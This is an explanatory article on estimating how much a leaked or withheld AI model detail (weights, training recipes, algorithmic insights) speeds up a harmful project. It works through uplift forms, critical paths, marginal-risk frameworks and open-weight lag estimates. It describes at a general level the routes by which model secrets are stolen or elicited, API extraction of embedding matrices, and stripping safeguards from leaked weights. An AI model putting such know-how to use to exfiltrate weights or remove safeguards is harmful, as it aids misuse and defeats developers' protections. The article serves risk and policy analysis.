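# Estimating how much a leaked or withheld AI model detail speeds up a harmful project

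## Model details and how they get out

Developers of large AI models publish some of the information about how they built and run those models. They keep much of the rest secret, to protect a commercial lead or because they fear misuse. A *model detail* is any piece of this information, or any file that embodies it, from a single training setting to the complete trained model. When a detail leaks, or when a developer considers withholding one, anyone concerned with misuse will want to know how much sooner, more cheaply or more reliably somebody could do harm with it than without it. That depends first on the type of detail, since some are useful immediately and others only to a well-equipped research team.

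### How developers build a large model

A large AI model is a neural network, which is made up of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. The strength of each connection is a number called a *weight*, and a large model has billions of weights. In training, software sets the weights automatically by feeding the network examples, measuring its errors and adjusting the weights to reduce those errors. Most leading models use a network design called the transformer, whose "attention" mechanism picks out the parts of an input that matter most, such as the words that are key to a sentence's meaning.

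Compute, data and algorithms are the main inputs to an AI model. Compute is processing power, which comes from specialised chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs). Data is the text, code, images and other material the model learns from. Algorithms, in the broad sense meant here, are the methods developers use to get a capable model from a given amount of compute and data. A better method can greatly reduce the hardware needed.

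According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, developing a leading AI system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. Developers first collect data, remove duplicates and filter out harmful material. In pre-training, they run tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months while the model learns general patterns from billions or trillions of examples. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but still needs to be shaped for use in post-training. Developers fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller and more specific set of examples, and they apply reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalizes bad ones. The rewards can be based on people's preferences, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or, in mathematics and programming, on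 a check of whether the answer is correct.

Running the finished model to produce outputs is called inference. This also takes compute, and using more of it can improve the answers. "Reasoning" models, for example, generate intermediate steps before they give a final answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes recent improvements increasingly to post-training and extra compute at inference, whereas earlier gains came mostly from larger models and more training data. If that is right, a growing share of the details developers have reason to hide concerns these later stages, where trying someone else's method takes much less compute than a full pre-training run.

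### The kinds of detail

Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, made an early attempt to sort these details in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). She divided them into access to the model itself, components that help outsiders analyse its risks, and components that help them replicate it. The replication group includes the technical paper, the training code, and settings and records from the training run. She put training data under risk analysis, but acknowledged that the groups overlap, since nobody can reproduce the same model without its original data.

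Security specialists have since focused mostly on a narrower category, the *algorithmic insight*. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) at RAND, a US non-profit research organisation, define it in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* as a novel technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves an AI system's efficiency, performance or similar qualities. They group insights by whether they apply before and during pre-training, after it, or at inference and deployment. The definition excludes weights and raw datasets. It also excludes general knowledge that is already public, unless a developer has packaged that knowledge into a proprietary implementation.

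The table below sets out the main kinds of detail. Most of its examples come from those two works.

| Detail | What it is | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | The numbers the model learned in training | The downloadable files of an open-weight model |
| Architecture | The design of the network | Mixture-of-experts, which routes each input through only part of the network |
| Hyperparameters | Settings that developers choose for a training run | Batch size, the number of examples the model processes between adjustments of its weights |
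| Training code | The software that carries out training | Code that spreads the memory burden over many chips so that a larger model fits |
| Datasets | The material from which the model learns | The Pile, a public collection of varied text |
| Training recipe | The combination of data, methods and settings that yields a good model | A complete RLHF pipeline |
| Inference methods | Ways to run a trained model faster, more cheaply or to better effect | Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and a large one verifies it |
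| The bare fact that something works | Knowledge that an approach succeeds, without the method | The knowledge that training models to reason before they answer pays off |

The last row counts as a detail because a rival who learns that an approach works can put money and staff into it with more confidence that it is not a dead end.

### Six properties of an insight

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe insights by six properties. Four (complexity and size, access, medium, and observability) affect how hard an insight is to protect. The other two, transferability and shelf life, affect its value to whoever obtains it.

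Complexity and size refer to how much information a person would have to take to leak an insight. One sentence is enough to convey the well-known finding that, for a fixed amount of compute, developers often did better to train a smaller model on more data. A custom training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines of code. Access is the number of people who need the insight to do their jobs. A handful of researchers can keep a new training idea to themselves, but a method for scheduling users' requests has to be shared with the engineers who keep the service running, any of whom could leak it.

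The medium is where the insight is held. A training recipe may exist in code, internal documentation and its developers' heads at the same time, so a thief can copy the code, steal the document or get a developer to talk. Observability is how easily outsiders can detect the insight from the product. A subtle training trick may leave no trace in the finished model, but the general idea behind the first reasoning models was visible to anyone who used them.

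Transferability is how well an insight carries over to other models, hardware and tasks. RLHF transfers well because a developer can apply it to almost any language model it can train. Shelf life is how long the insight keeps its value, which can end when a better technique comes along or someone else makes the same discovery. Even an ingenious training technique gives a lead of only weeks if rivals would have worked it out in that time.

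Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong correlation between an insight's value and its size, so a valuable insight may be small enough to steal easily. Their example is the attention mechanism at the heart of the transformer. Experts at their workshop thought it was compact enough that it could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The point is fair, although the leak is hypothetical because Google researchers published the mechanism.

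### How details leave a developer

Developers release many model details deliberately. Solaiman arranged the options along a gradient from fully closed systems, through staged release, hosted access and access through a programming interface (API), to downloadable and fully open systems. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months so that researchers could study possible harms between releases. Stability AI also planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion on hosted servers for a time before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

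RAND's study drew on a May 2025 workshop where 20 experts in security and AI research consistently ranked human intelligence, the gathering of secrets through people, as their top concern. An adversary can do this without bribes or threats by steering an apparently innocent conversation, at a conference dinner or in an online forum, towards what they want to know. Intelligence officers call this elicitation. AI researchers are used to discussing their work openly and may not realise which technical points their employer regards as secret. People who change jobs also take what they know with them, sometimes without recognising it as proprietary.

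Theft includes hacking, bribery and planting employees. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 methods of unauthorised acquisition in nine categories, though some of these overlap with staff talk and accidental disclosure. Of the 44, 38 come from earlier RAND work on stealing model weights. They cite a 2025 US indictment as a real case of the risk from former employees. Prosecutors alleged that a Chinese national at a major American technology firm uploaded proprietary technical information and left to start his own company. An indictment is an accusation, and it does not establish how anyone used the material.

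It is unclear how well the leading developers could resist a determined thief. The Financial Times, citing two unnamed people, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level security scale, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Reuters could not verify the report. Level 3 defences would probably stop criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders, but stopping the standard operations of the leading state-backed groups takes level 4.

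An accidental leak can begin without an adversary. Someone may misconfigure a database and leave it open to the internet, or forget an old copy of a code repository on a laptop. According to the earlier RAND work, more than 11 per cent of reported US data breaches across all industries involved unintentional disclosure by the organisation itself. A newer risk is that a coding assistant with access to a firm's whole codebase will reproduce a secret technique in its suggestions to an employee who isn't cleared to see it.

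Finally, outsiders can work out some details from a model's behaviour. OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an API without giving the size of each version, but Solaiman records that outsiders determined the sizes by running a public set of tests through the API. Researchers have also used ordinary API access to extract OpenAI models' embedding matrices, the part of the weights that converts pieces of text into numbers. The experts RAND consulted for its earlier work disagreed widely about how plausible it is that anyone could recover a large model's full weights this way.

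The experts in the 2025 study judged that even an amateur with a few days and $1,000 to spend could use several routes, including exposed passwords, misconfigured systems and former employees. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues collected yes-or-no ratings and converted the totals to a five-point scale, so a high score reflects agreement that a route is feasible. It doesn't measure how often anyone has used the route or how much information gets through. A copied repository includes the exact settings, whereas a remark at a party may convey the idea without the practical knowledge needed to make it work.

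### Weights and insights compared

The clearest division among model details is between weights and insights. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, anyone who obtains the weights of a leading model has a capability that is ready to deploy, because they can run and fine-tune the model without doing any research of their own. They can also remove its safeguards, and the developer can't filter their requests or ban their accounts as it could if it served the model from its own computers. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, called such safeguards "effectively meaningless" in a model whose weights are public. The same would be true of a model whose weights were stolen.

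A model is "ready to deploy" only for someone with suitable hardware. According to *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025), the recommended set-up for running DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese open-weight model, on one's own machines was eight Nvidia H200 GPUs, which cost at least $256,000 at early-2025 prices, excluding servers. Renting machines avoids this upfront cost, and small models that developers had trained to imitate DeepSeek's reasoning model could run on a personal computer. Hardware is therefore a real obstacle for an individual who wants to run a very large model, but a trivial one for a company or a state.

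An insight is valuable because its new owner can use it to build better models, generation after generation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues imagine an adversary that had obtained the core techniques of RLHF before they were published. The adversary would have had no model to deploy, but could have made every language model it trained from then on far more usable. For this reason, they consider certain insights more valuable strategically than any single model. They add that exploiting an insight requires compute, data and engineers, though an actor without these might still sell the insight to one that has them.

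The division between weights and insights is blurry. Someone who has the weights can learn from them some of the techniques used to make the model. Some insights can also be used almost immediately. Fine-tuning methods, prompting techniques and the software that lets a model use tools take relatively few resources to apply, and a small team could use them to improve a base model that anyone can download.

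Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not try to quantify the impact of stealing particular insights, and they leave each organisation to decide which of its insights are sensitive. Factors outside their scope include an insight's potential to enable harmful capabilities and the likelihood that somebody else would discover it independently. Anyone who wants to know what a given leak changed has to estimate both of these factors.

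## What counterfactual uplift means

*Counterfactual uplift* brings both of these factors into a single comparison. Take an actor with a harmful project and compare two versions of events. In one version the actor has the detail. In the other it lacks the detail but still has everything else it could find, buy or work out for itself. Uplift is the difference between the results:

uplift = result with the detail − result without the detail

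The *baseline* is the result an actor would get without the detail. It is rarely zero, because an actor that fails to obtain a secret training recipe will probably use a published one.

The actor and the project must be the same with and without the detail. Comparing a well-funded team that has a leaked recipe with an amateur who doesn't would confuse the effect of the recipe with the effect of money. A detail's uplift therefore depends on who the actor is. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, pointed out that different parts of one AI publication help different people. Code matters most to less capable actors, because experts could reconstruct it from the paper, while weights matter most to actors who can't afford to train a model.

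### Four forms of uplift

The "result" in the comparison can be any of four things.

| Form | How to calculate it | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time saved | Months to finish without the detail, minus months with it | A tested recipe spares a team months of trial and error |
| Cost saved | Cost without the detail, minus cost with it | An efficient training method cuts the bill for chips |
| Change in the chance of success | Probability with the detail, minus probability without it | Proof that an approach works stops a team from abandoning it |
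| Change in the scale of harm | Harm from a successful project with the detail, minus harm without it | A faster way to run a model lets a fraudster reach more victims |

One detail can provide a lot of one form of uplift and none of another. Suppose a method doubles the amount of text a given set of chips can produce. A fraudster who sends a fixed number of scam messages halves the computing bill but does the same harm. If chips limit the number of messages, the fraudster can send twice as many for the same money, which is a gain in scale. A group that needs a model to solve one hard technical problem may save a few minutes, but if the problem is beyond the model, the method doesn't change the group's chance of success.

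The form of uplift can also depend on an actor's limits. Suppose a detail reduces the cost of a project from $1.5 million to $900,000. A group with $5 million saves $600,000. A group with $1 million could not have finished the project without the detail, so it mainly gains a chance of success.

Anyone who sets a limit on risk has to choose among these forms, sometimes without noticing. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a rule that an AI system must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of economic damage by more than a set number of percentage points. This rule fixes the amount of harm and measures the change in its probability. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta's 2025 safety framework used an all-or-nothing version, in which a model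 reached the "critical" level only if a given threat scenario would not occur without it. Taken literally, this test gives no weight to a detail that makes an attack happen two years earlier than it otherwise would.

Chance and scale combine into expected harm, which is the probability that the project succeeds multiplied by the harm if it does. If a detail raises the probability from 10 to 12 per cent and the harm from $50 million to $60 million, expected harm rises from $5 million to $7.2 million. Time and cost are harder to include and are usually clearer when reported separately.

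### Why a faster stage may not mean a faster project

Time saved is the easiest form of uplift to get wrong, because a detail usually speeds up one stage of a project, while the harm depends on when the whole project finishes. Suppose building a model takes 10 months and getting materials, which happens in parallel, takes 14. A final stage of 4 months can start only when both are done, so the project takes 14 + 4 = 18 months. The longest chain of dependent stages, which planners call the *critical path*, runs through the materials in this example.

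Now a leaked detail cuts the time needed to build the model from 10 months to 4. The actor still has to wait 14 months for the materials, so the project still takes 18 months and the detail saves nothing. In general:

project time = the longer of (model time, materials time) + final stage

The table shows how the same detail fares when the materials take less time.

| Time to get materials | Project without the detail | Project with the detail | Time saved |
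| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 months | 14 + 4 = 18 months | 14 + 4 = 18 months | 0 |
| 6 months | 10 + 4 = 14 months | 6 + 4 = 10 months | 4 months |
| 3 months | 10 + 4 = 14 months | 4 + 4 = 8 months | 6 months |

When the materials take six months, the model holds up the project at first. Once the detail cuts the model stage below six months, the materials hold it up instead, so the last two of the six months saved on the model don't shorten the project. The actor gains the full six months only if the materials arrive within four months or the stages run in sequence. For instance, if nobody could order the materials until the model was finished, the original project would take 10 + 14 + 4 = 28 months, and the detail would cut it to 22.

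Savings from separate developments do not add up, either. In the earlier case, materials take 14 months. If a new supplier later offers them in six, an actor without the detail would finish in 14 months instead of 18, and an actor with it would finish in 10. The detail saved no time when it leaked but would now save four months, so an estimate made on the day of a leak can go out of date even if the detail itself does not change.

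Even when the finishing date does not move, the actor may gain in other ways. It pays for fewer months of staff and computing, and it may have time for more attempts. Suppose each attempt to build the model has an independent 50 per cent chance of failing, and the actor finds out only at the end. In the 14 months before the materials arrive, the actor can make one ten-month attempt without the detail or three four-month attempts with it. With the detail, the chance of having a working model when the materials arrive is 87.5 per cent instead of 50 per cent.

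This is why estimating the speed-up has to start with looking at the whole project and finding out what is holding it up. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide by the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, similarly recommends paying particular attention to a model's "bottleneck capabilities", the ones whose presence or absence most directly determines whether a harm can happen.

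### Usefulness, commercial value and total risk

People often judge uplift by something easier to see, especially how useful the detail looks. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, observe that open language models can give accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. The same information is also on the public internet, and they add that access to information might not be a major barrier to such an attack. Researchers try to measure uplift directly with trials that give some participants AI help and others only a search engine.

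Commercial value is another poor guide to uplift. If a training run costs $300 million, a trick that makes it 10 per cent cheaper is worth $30 million to a rival developer. It is worth nothing to a criminal group that downloads a free model and fine-tunes it, because the group never pays for pre-training. A reliable way to strip the safeguards from an open-weight model is of little use to a rival developer but may be what the criminal group lacks. Commercial value is a better guide when the harmful actor is a state that trains its own large models, since it has much the same needs as a company.

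Uplift is also different from total risk. If an actor has a 30 per cent chance of success with existing tools and a 31 per cent chance with the detail, the total risk is high but the uplift is one percentage point. If the detail raises the chance from zero to 5 per cent, the total is far lower but the uplift is five times as large. Williams and colleagues call the total *absolute risk* and consider it generally harder to measure than a difference, because catastrophes are rare and there is little evidence for estimating their probability.

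### The marginal-risk framework

Kapoor and colleagues turned this kind of comparison into a procedure. Their subject was *open foundation models*, meaning large general-purpose models with widely available weights. They define *marginal risk* as the extent to which these models increase the risk to society from intentional misuse, beyond the risk from closed models or from existing technology such as web search. Their framework borrows from threat modelling in computer security and has six steps:

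1. Identify the threat. Name the misuse, explain how someone would carry it out, and specify who that might be and what resources they have.
2. Establish the existing risk. Find out how much of this misuse would happen without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences. These may be technical, such as spam filters, or legal, such as criminal penalties.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. Given the existing risk and defences, work out what open models add.
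5. Consider how easily defenders could respond. They may adapt old defences or build new ones, perhaps using the same models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, including any forecast of how quickly models will improve or become cheaper to run.

The same researchers tested the framework twice, with very different results. In February 2024, they judged the marginal risk low for the automated detection of software vulnerabilities. They noted that attackers already had tools such as fuzzers, which bombard a program with unexpected inputs to expose flaws, and that defenders could use such tools too and patch what they found. They also knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating the work with open models. But models have improved a great deal since then, and the researchers assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that stronger models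 would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Anyone using the framework today would have to re-examine both assumptions.

For sexual images of real people made without their consent, they found considerable marginal risk. People had made such images with Photoshop long before open models, and one Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000. But once someone had fine-tuned an open model to depict a specific person, even a non-expert could easily produce images of that person. Many open models could run on a phone or laptop, so there was little hope of stopping their spread. The researchers thought it more feasible to act against the distribution of the fine-tuned models and the images.

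They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found the analysis incomplete in six of them. They concluded that none of these six studies was enough on its own to demonstrate a marginal risk, though they did not conclude that the studies were wrong.

The framework also applies to a model detail if the detail takes the place of the open model. Counterfactual uplift is then the part of the fourth step that concerns a single actor. Marginal risk is broader because it covers every actor who might obtain the detail and accounts for how defenders respond. Analysts who stop at uplift will overstate the danger wherever existing defences would cope. They may also understate it if they consider only the most capable actor, who often has the least to gain.

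The idea caught on quickly, and in January 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recorded a "high-level consensus" that greater openness should be judged by how much it adds to existing risk. But Tse and colleagues report that most current evaluations still do not systematically compare models with such baselines, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats the counterfactual risk of open-weight models relative to closed ones as unresolved.

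Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not weigh the risks of releasing a model against the benefits, so it cannot be used to decide whether to release one. It also does not cover dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

### Objections to judging risk at the margin

Later critics have focused on the choice of baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. Developers' safety policies use the two inconsistently. If each new model is compared only with its predecessors, every step can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. A post on the online forum LessWrong, *marginal risk is bs*, gives the example of ten companies that each raise the risk by 1 per cent in a month and together raise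 it by 10 per cent.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a 2025 report from an industry body whose members include Google, Meta and OpenAI, calls this problem "risk creep". But it also notes that a fixed baseline could put a careful developer at a disadvantage while others press ahead with weaker safeguards, and it does not settle whether to use one.

Williams and colleagues focus on companies that take a competitor's model as the baseline. As of October 2025, they counted at least six whose safety frameworks explicitly or implicitly referred to this comparison. OpenAI's framework, for example, allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI could do so only if the overall risk did not rise meaningfully, it announced the change, and its safeguards remained stronger than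 the competitor's.

According to Williams and colleagues, weaker safeguards leave misuse unchanged only under demanding conditions. Malicious actors must know that the riskier model exists, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues think the last condition is unlikely to hold, because models with different strengths can do more harm in combination. Leaked details can also combine. Someone who examines two leaks separately may find no uplift from either and miss that together they make a project possible.

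A deeper difficulty arises when several actors could each cause the same harm. A commenter on the LessWrong post gave an extreme example. Suppose that three developers each have an 80 per cent chance of building an AI system that could kill everyone, that each has only a 10 per cent chance of making its system safe, and that the first system built determines the outcome for everyone. The probability of disaster is 89.3 per cent. With only two developers, it would still be 86.4 per cent, so each of the three could claim to add less than three percentage points to the risk, even though there would be no risk without the three of them.

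Williams and colleagues give a legal example of this point, in which a worker has been employed at five asbestos mines and exposure at any two is enough to cause fatal disease. Each company can argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all of them liable.

These are strong objections to using marginal risk as an excuse, but weaker objections to measuring it. How much a leaked detail helped a particular group is still the difference between having the detail and not having it, even if that difference is small or others were behaving recklessly. A developer deciding what to publish also has to consider that its reasoning will apply to many other releases. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that researchers should disregard the claim that a publication adds only a little to what is already available, and should instead choose the policy they would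 want the whole field to follow. That means estimating the uplift from all the details that the same argument would release, as well as from the one under discussion.

### Leaks and decisions to withhold

Estimating uplift means comparing what happens with the detail to what happens without it, but which of the two can be observed depends on whether the detail has leaked. After a leak, investigators may be able to observe what an actor did with the detail, but they must reconstruct what it would have done otherwise. A developer considering whether to withhold a detail can observe what happens while it is secret, and must predict what actors would do if they had it.

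A leak may also reach different people than publication would. Publication informs defenders as well as attackers, and software companies can often fix a newly disclosed vulnerability within weeks. Shevlane and Dafoe expect publication to help defenders less in AI, where misuse often exploits habits that are hard to change, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. Still, a secret theft doesn't inform defenders. A stolen model may also spread beyond the thief. Tse and colleagues warn that a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and release the altered version for ordinary users to run.

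The most important difference is that nobody can undo a leak. Once weights have leaked, users can keep sharing them through peer-to-peer networks even if the developer objects. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about deliberate open release, which can't be reversed if serious harm follows. A developer that withholds a detail can still release it later. Seger and colleagues therefore recommend keeping some highly capable models closed at first, since they may become safe to release as society's defences improve. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI released its model GLM-5.3 gradually, first to vetted security partners for testing and then more widely, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

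A simple estimate of uplift leaves out the value of being able to wait. Suppose a detail is equally likely to be harmless or dangerous, and releasing it brings a benefit of 10 units if it is harmless and a net harm of 30 if it is dangerous. Immediate release has an expected value of −10, and permanent secrecy has a value of zero. If six months of testing would show whether the detail is dangerous, and the delay would reduce the benefit by 2 units, the developer can wait and release the detail only if it proves harmless. That plan has an expected value of +4. A leak on the first day makes the plan impossible, and the expected value falls to −10. The developer can wait only while the detail remains secret, however, and a rival that makes the same discovery and publishes it can also end that secrecy.

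## What the actor would obtain anyway

An actor that doesn't get a leaked detail may still acquire the same knowledge another way. Shevlane and Dafoe call this *counterfactual possession*. The sooner and more certainly the actor would acquire the knowledge anyway, the less a leak or publication changes. Setting a baseline therefore mostly means estimating how long the actor would otherwise have waited.

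### Three routes to the same knowledge

The actor may work the detail out for itself, which Shevlane and Dafoe call independent discovery. They think this is more likely for a software flaw than for a scientific result, because flaws are usually easier to find. They note that many groups could recreate an AI model from a research paper, but very few outside the AI research community may have been capable of the original idea. They also warn against setting the baseline by the most capable actor. A state that runs disinformation campaigns might employ researchers who could invent a text generator unaided, but most fraudsters could not invent one.

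Attackers may also share knowledge with each other, so a detail that one group discovers independently can help all the others.

The remaining route is publication by somebody else, such as a rival developer or a university team. The actor then only has to notice the publication and be able to use it. The knowledge may also become public in pieces. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies of OpenAI's GPT-3 and eight similar models, describes a "diffusion cascade", in which datasets, smaller models, software tools and accounts of methods are released one at a time and together make a closed model easier to reproduce. An analyst who expects the whole secret to appear in a single paper may therefore overestimate how long the actor would have taken to obtain it.

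### Combining the routes

The actor needs only one route to succeed. In the simplest model, each route has a constant chance of success per month, whatever has happened so far. A route with an average wait of 24 months then succeeds at a rate of 1/24 per month.

Suppose the actor's own research would take 24 months on average, and outside publication would take 6. The chance that neither has delivered the detail after *t* months is the product of two separate chances:

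P(still waiting after *t* months) = e^(−*t*/24) × e^(−*t*/6) = e^(−*t* × (1/24 + 1/6))

The rates add, so the two routes together behave like a single route with a rate of 5/24 per month:

expected wait = 1 / (1/24 + 1/6) = 24/5 = 4.8 months

Four times out of five, the detail is published before the actor discovers it independently, and the actor's own research shortens the average wait by only 1.2 months. The actor has a 29 per cent chance of waiting more than six months and an 8 per cent chance of waiting more than a year. A leak today would save it an average wait of 4.8 months, but the project would finish that much sooner only if the missing detail was what was delaying it.

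Sharing between attackers adds more terms to the sum. If another attacker would pass the detail on after 12 months on average, the expected wait falls to 1 / (1/24 + 1/6 + 1/12), or about 3.4 months. Sharing can matter far more when nobody publishes. If ten groups each need 24 months on average and share everything, they will wait only 2.4 months on average for the first success.

These figures depend on the assumption of constant rates. Real research accumulates, so a team two years into a problem is usually closer to solving it than a team that has just started. If publication were certain to come after exactly 6 months and the actor's own discovery after exactly 24, the wait would be 6 months. The model gives a shorter wait because it allows for lucky early discoveries. It also treats the routes as independent, but cheaper chips or a helpful earlier paper would speed up both the actor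 and the outside researchers. The actor would therefore be less likely to make an early discovery when publication is late.

A bigger error can come from assuming that an outsider will eventually publish. If there is a 30 per cent chance that none ever will, the expected wait is 0.7 × 4.8 + 0.3 × 24 = 10.6 months, more than twice the original figure. An estimate of the typical delay is of little use without an estimate of that chance.

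### How long the wait has been in practice

The best-known test of independent discovery is the Nth Country Experiment, which the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, began in 1964 to see whether a few capable physicists without access to secrets could design a nuclear bomb. The laboratory gave the job to two young men with doctorates and no background in weapons, and a third later replaced one of them. Using only unclassified sources, they produced a design after about three person-years of work over two and a half years. They later recalled being told that it would probably have worked.

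On this evidence, secrecy about the design would have delayed a small, competent team by no more than a few years. But the physicists had advantages that the first bomb designers lacked. They knew a bomb was possible, governments had already published much of the nuclear physics, and the laboratory's experts gave them likely results for the tests they wanted to run. They also worked only on paper, so a country that repeated their success would still have needed to obtain plutonium or enriched uranium.

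Two more recent cases involve language models. When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it described the model in a paper but held back the weights of the larger versions. In August, two master's students at Brown University published a replica of the largest version, less than three months before OpenAI released its own. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, the students wanted to show that a malicious actor could easily do the same and that partial publication was therefore futile. This leaves open whether malicious actors would take the trouble. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, so that others could study the threat. The team at first gave the weights of the larger versions only to researchers who asked by email, then released them openly several months later.

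The replica shows that withholding the weights delayed access by about six months. It is much weaker evidence of how long OpenAI could have kept the method secret, because the students already had the paper. They also published in response to OpenAI's decision, and would have had no point to prove if OpenAI had released everything in February.

GPT-2 also shows how quickly an assessment of a single detail can go out of date. Some argued that the model posed little danger because propagandists would struggle to steer its text. Grover and CTRL, a model from the software company Salesforce, soon partly solved this problem by letting users specify details such as a title. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore recommend assessing the whole family of models and methods that a paper is likely to lead to.

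For GPT-3, the answer depends heavily on what counts as "the same knowledge". OpenAI published its paper in May 2020. Seven months later, Google's sister company DeepMind had trained a better model, Gopher, but did not release it. The first openly shared model of equal quality, Meta's OPT-175B, appeared 23 months after the paper, and even then researchers needed approval to download the full weights. Rethink Priorities found only one other explicit attempt to replicate GPT-3, by the research collective EleutherAI, and it had not succeeded.

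Someone who wanted GPT-3's weights in 2020 would thus have waited almost two years for an equivalent. The ideas behind GPT-3 might have taken less time to obtain. Rethink Priorities estimated that if OpenAI had not published the relevant papers, six months would have passed before anyone else discovered either a model of this ability or the *scaling laws* it relied on, which predict how models improve with size, data and compute. The 90 per cent interval ran from 1 to 18 months. This is an informed guess about something that never happened. It also concerns the fastest rival in the world, so a less capable actor would have had to wait longer unless that rival published.

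Rethink Priorities also found that DeepMind and Google's AI laboratories already had the engineers, data and computing power to build a model like GPT-3. They had not realised how useful it would be or how predictably models would improve with size. Publicity about GPT-3's abilities did the most to speed up similar projects. Other developers mainly lacked computing power, so a leaked insight would have helped them less.

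OpenAI's later release of o1-preview is an example of a developer revealing a result but hiding the method. The model, released in September 2024, was trained to reason before answering. OpenAI did not disclose how it had trained the model, and it hid the full reasoning from users. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its reasoning model R1, along with a paper on its training. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put R1 130 days behind the first proprietary model to reach R1's score on a common index, which matches the time between the releases of o1-preview and R1. By contrast, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which used a set of unusual machine-learning problems, found that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4.

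If o1's recipe had leaked on launch day, an actor that would otherwise have waited for R1 would have gained about four months. A thief who took it earlier would have gained more, because OpenAI must have had the method for some time before the release. The case fits the idea that knowing an approach works can be enough to start rivals in the right direction, but it doesn't prove this, because DeepSeek may have been pursuing similar ideas before September.

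### How far open-weight models lag behind

For many actors, the baseline is now the best model they can download. Epoch AI, a research organisation, measures how far such models trail the leading closed ones. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model and finds the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better on Epoch's index of general capability. In May 2026, it reported that the lag had averaged four months since January. Its previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

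The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older on 70 short hacking tasks. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI had found gaps of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

Two newer estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones differ. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* assessed GLM-5.3 on Epoch AI's cyber index in October 2026. Raschka's general comparison, from 3 December 2026, found that the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

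| Estimate | Date | Capability | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months on average, or 6 if the open model's estimated score must be higher |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | About 3 months |

The true gap may be larger than the general figures suggest. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to public tests. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also acknowledges that testers often run open models through outside hosting companies that may degrade their performance, which would make the gap look larger than it is. Leading companies also keep some of their best models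 private, so they may have reached a given level well before the public record shows.

An average can also hide a large gap in the one capability that a harmful project needs. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind when its weights came out. But it trailed the leading US models by a wide margin when British and American government institutes tested its ability to develop exploits, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Someone estimating the effect of a leak on a hacking group should use the cyber figures and look for a test close to the group's task.

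Most of these measurements start with an open model and look back to find when closed models were equally good. After a leak, the relevant figure is how long an open model will take to match the leaked one. The two numbers can differ greatly when a closed model makes a sudden leap. Raschka found that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind at its release in 2024, but by then GPT-4 had gone more than a year without an open equal. In December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 on the index Raschka used, against 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The 93-day lag is for the score of 337, and nobody yet knows how long an open model will take to reach 368.

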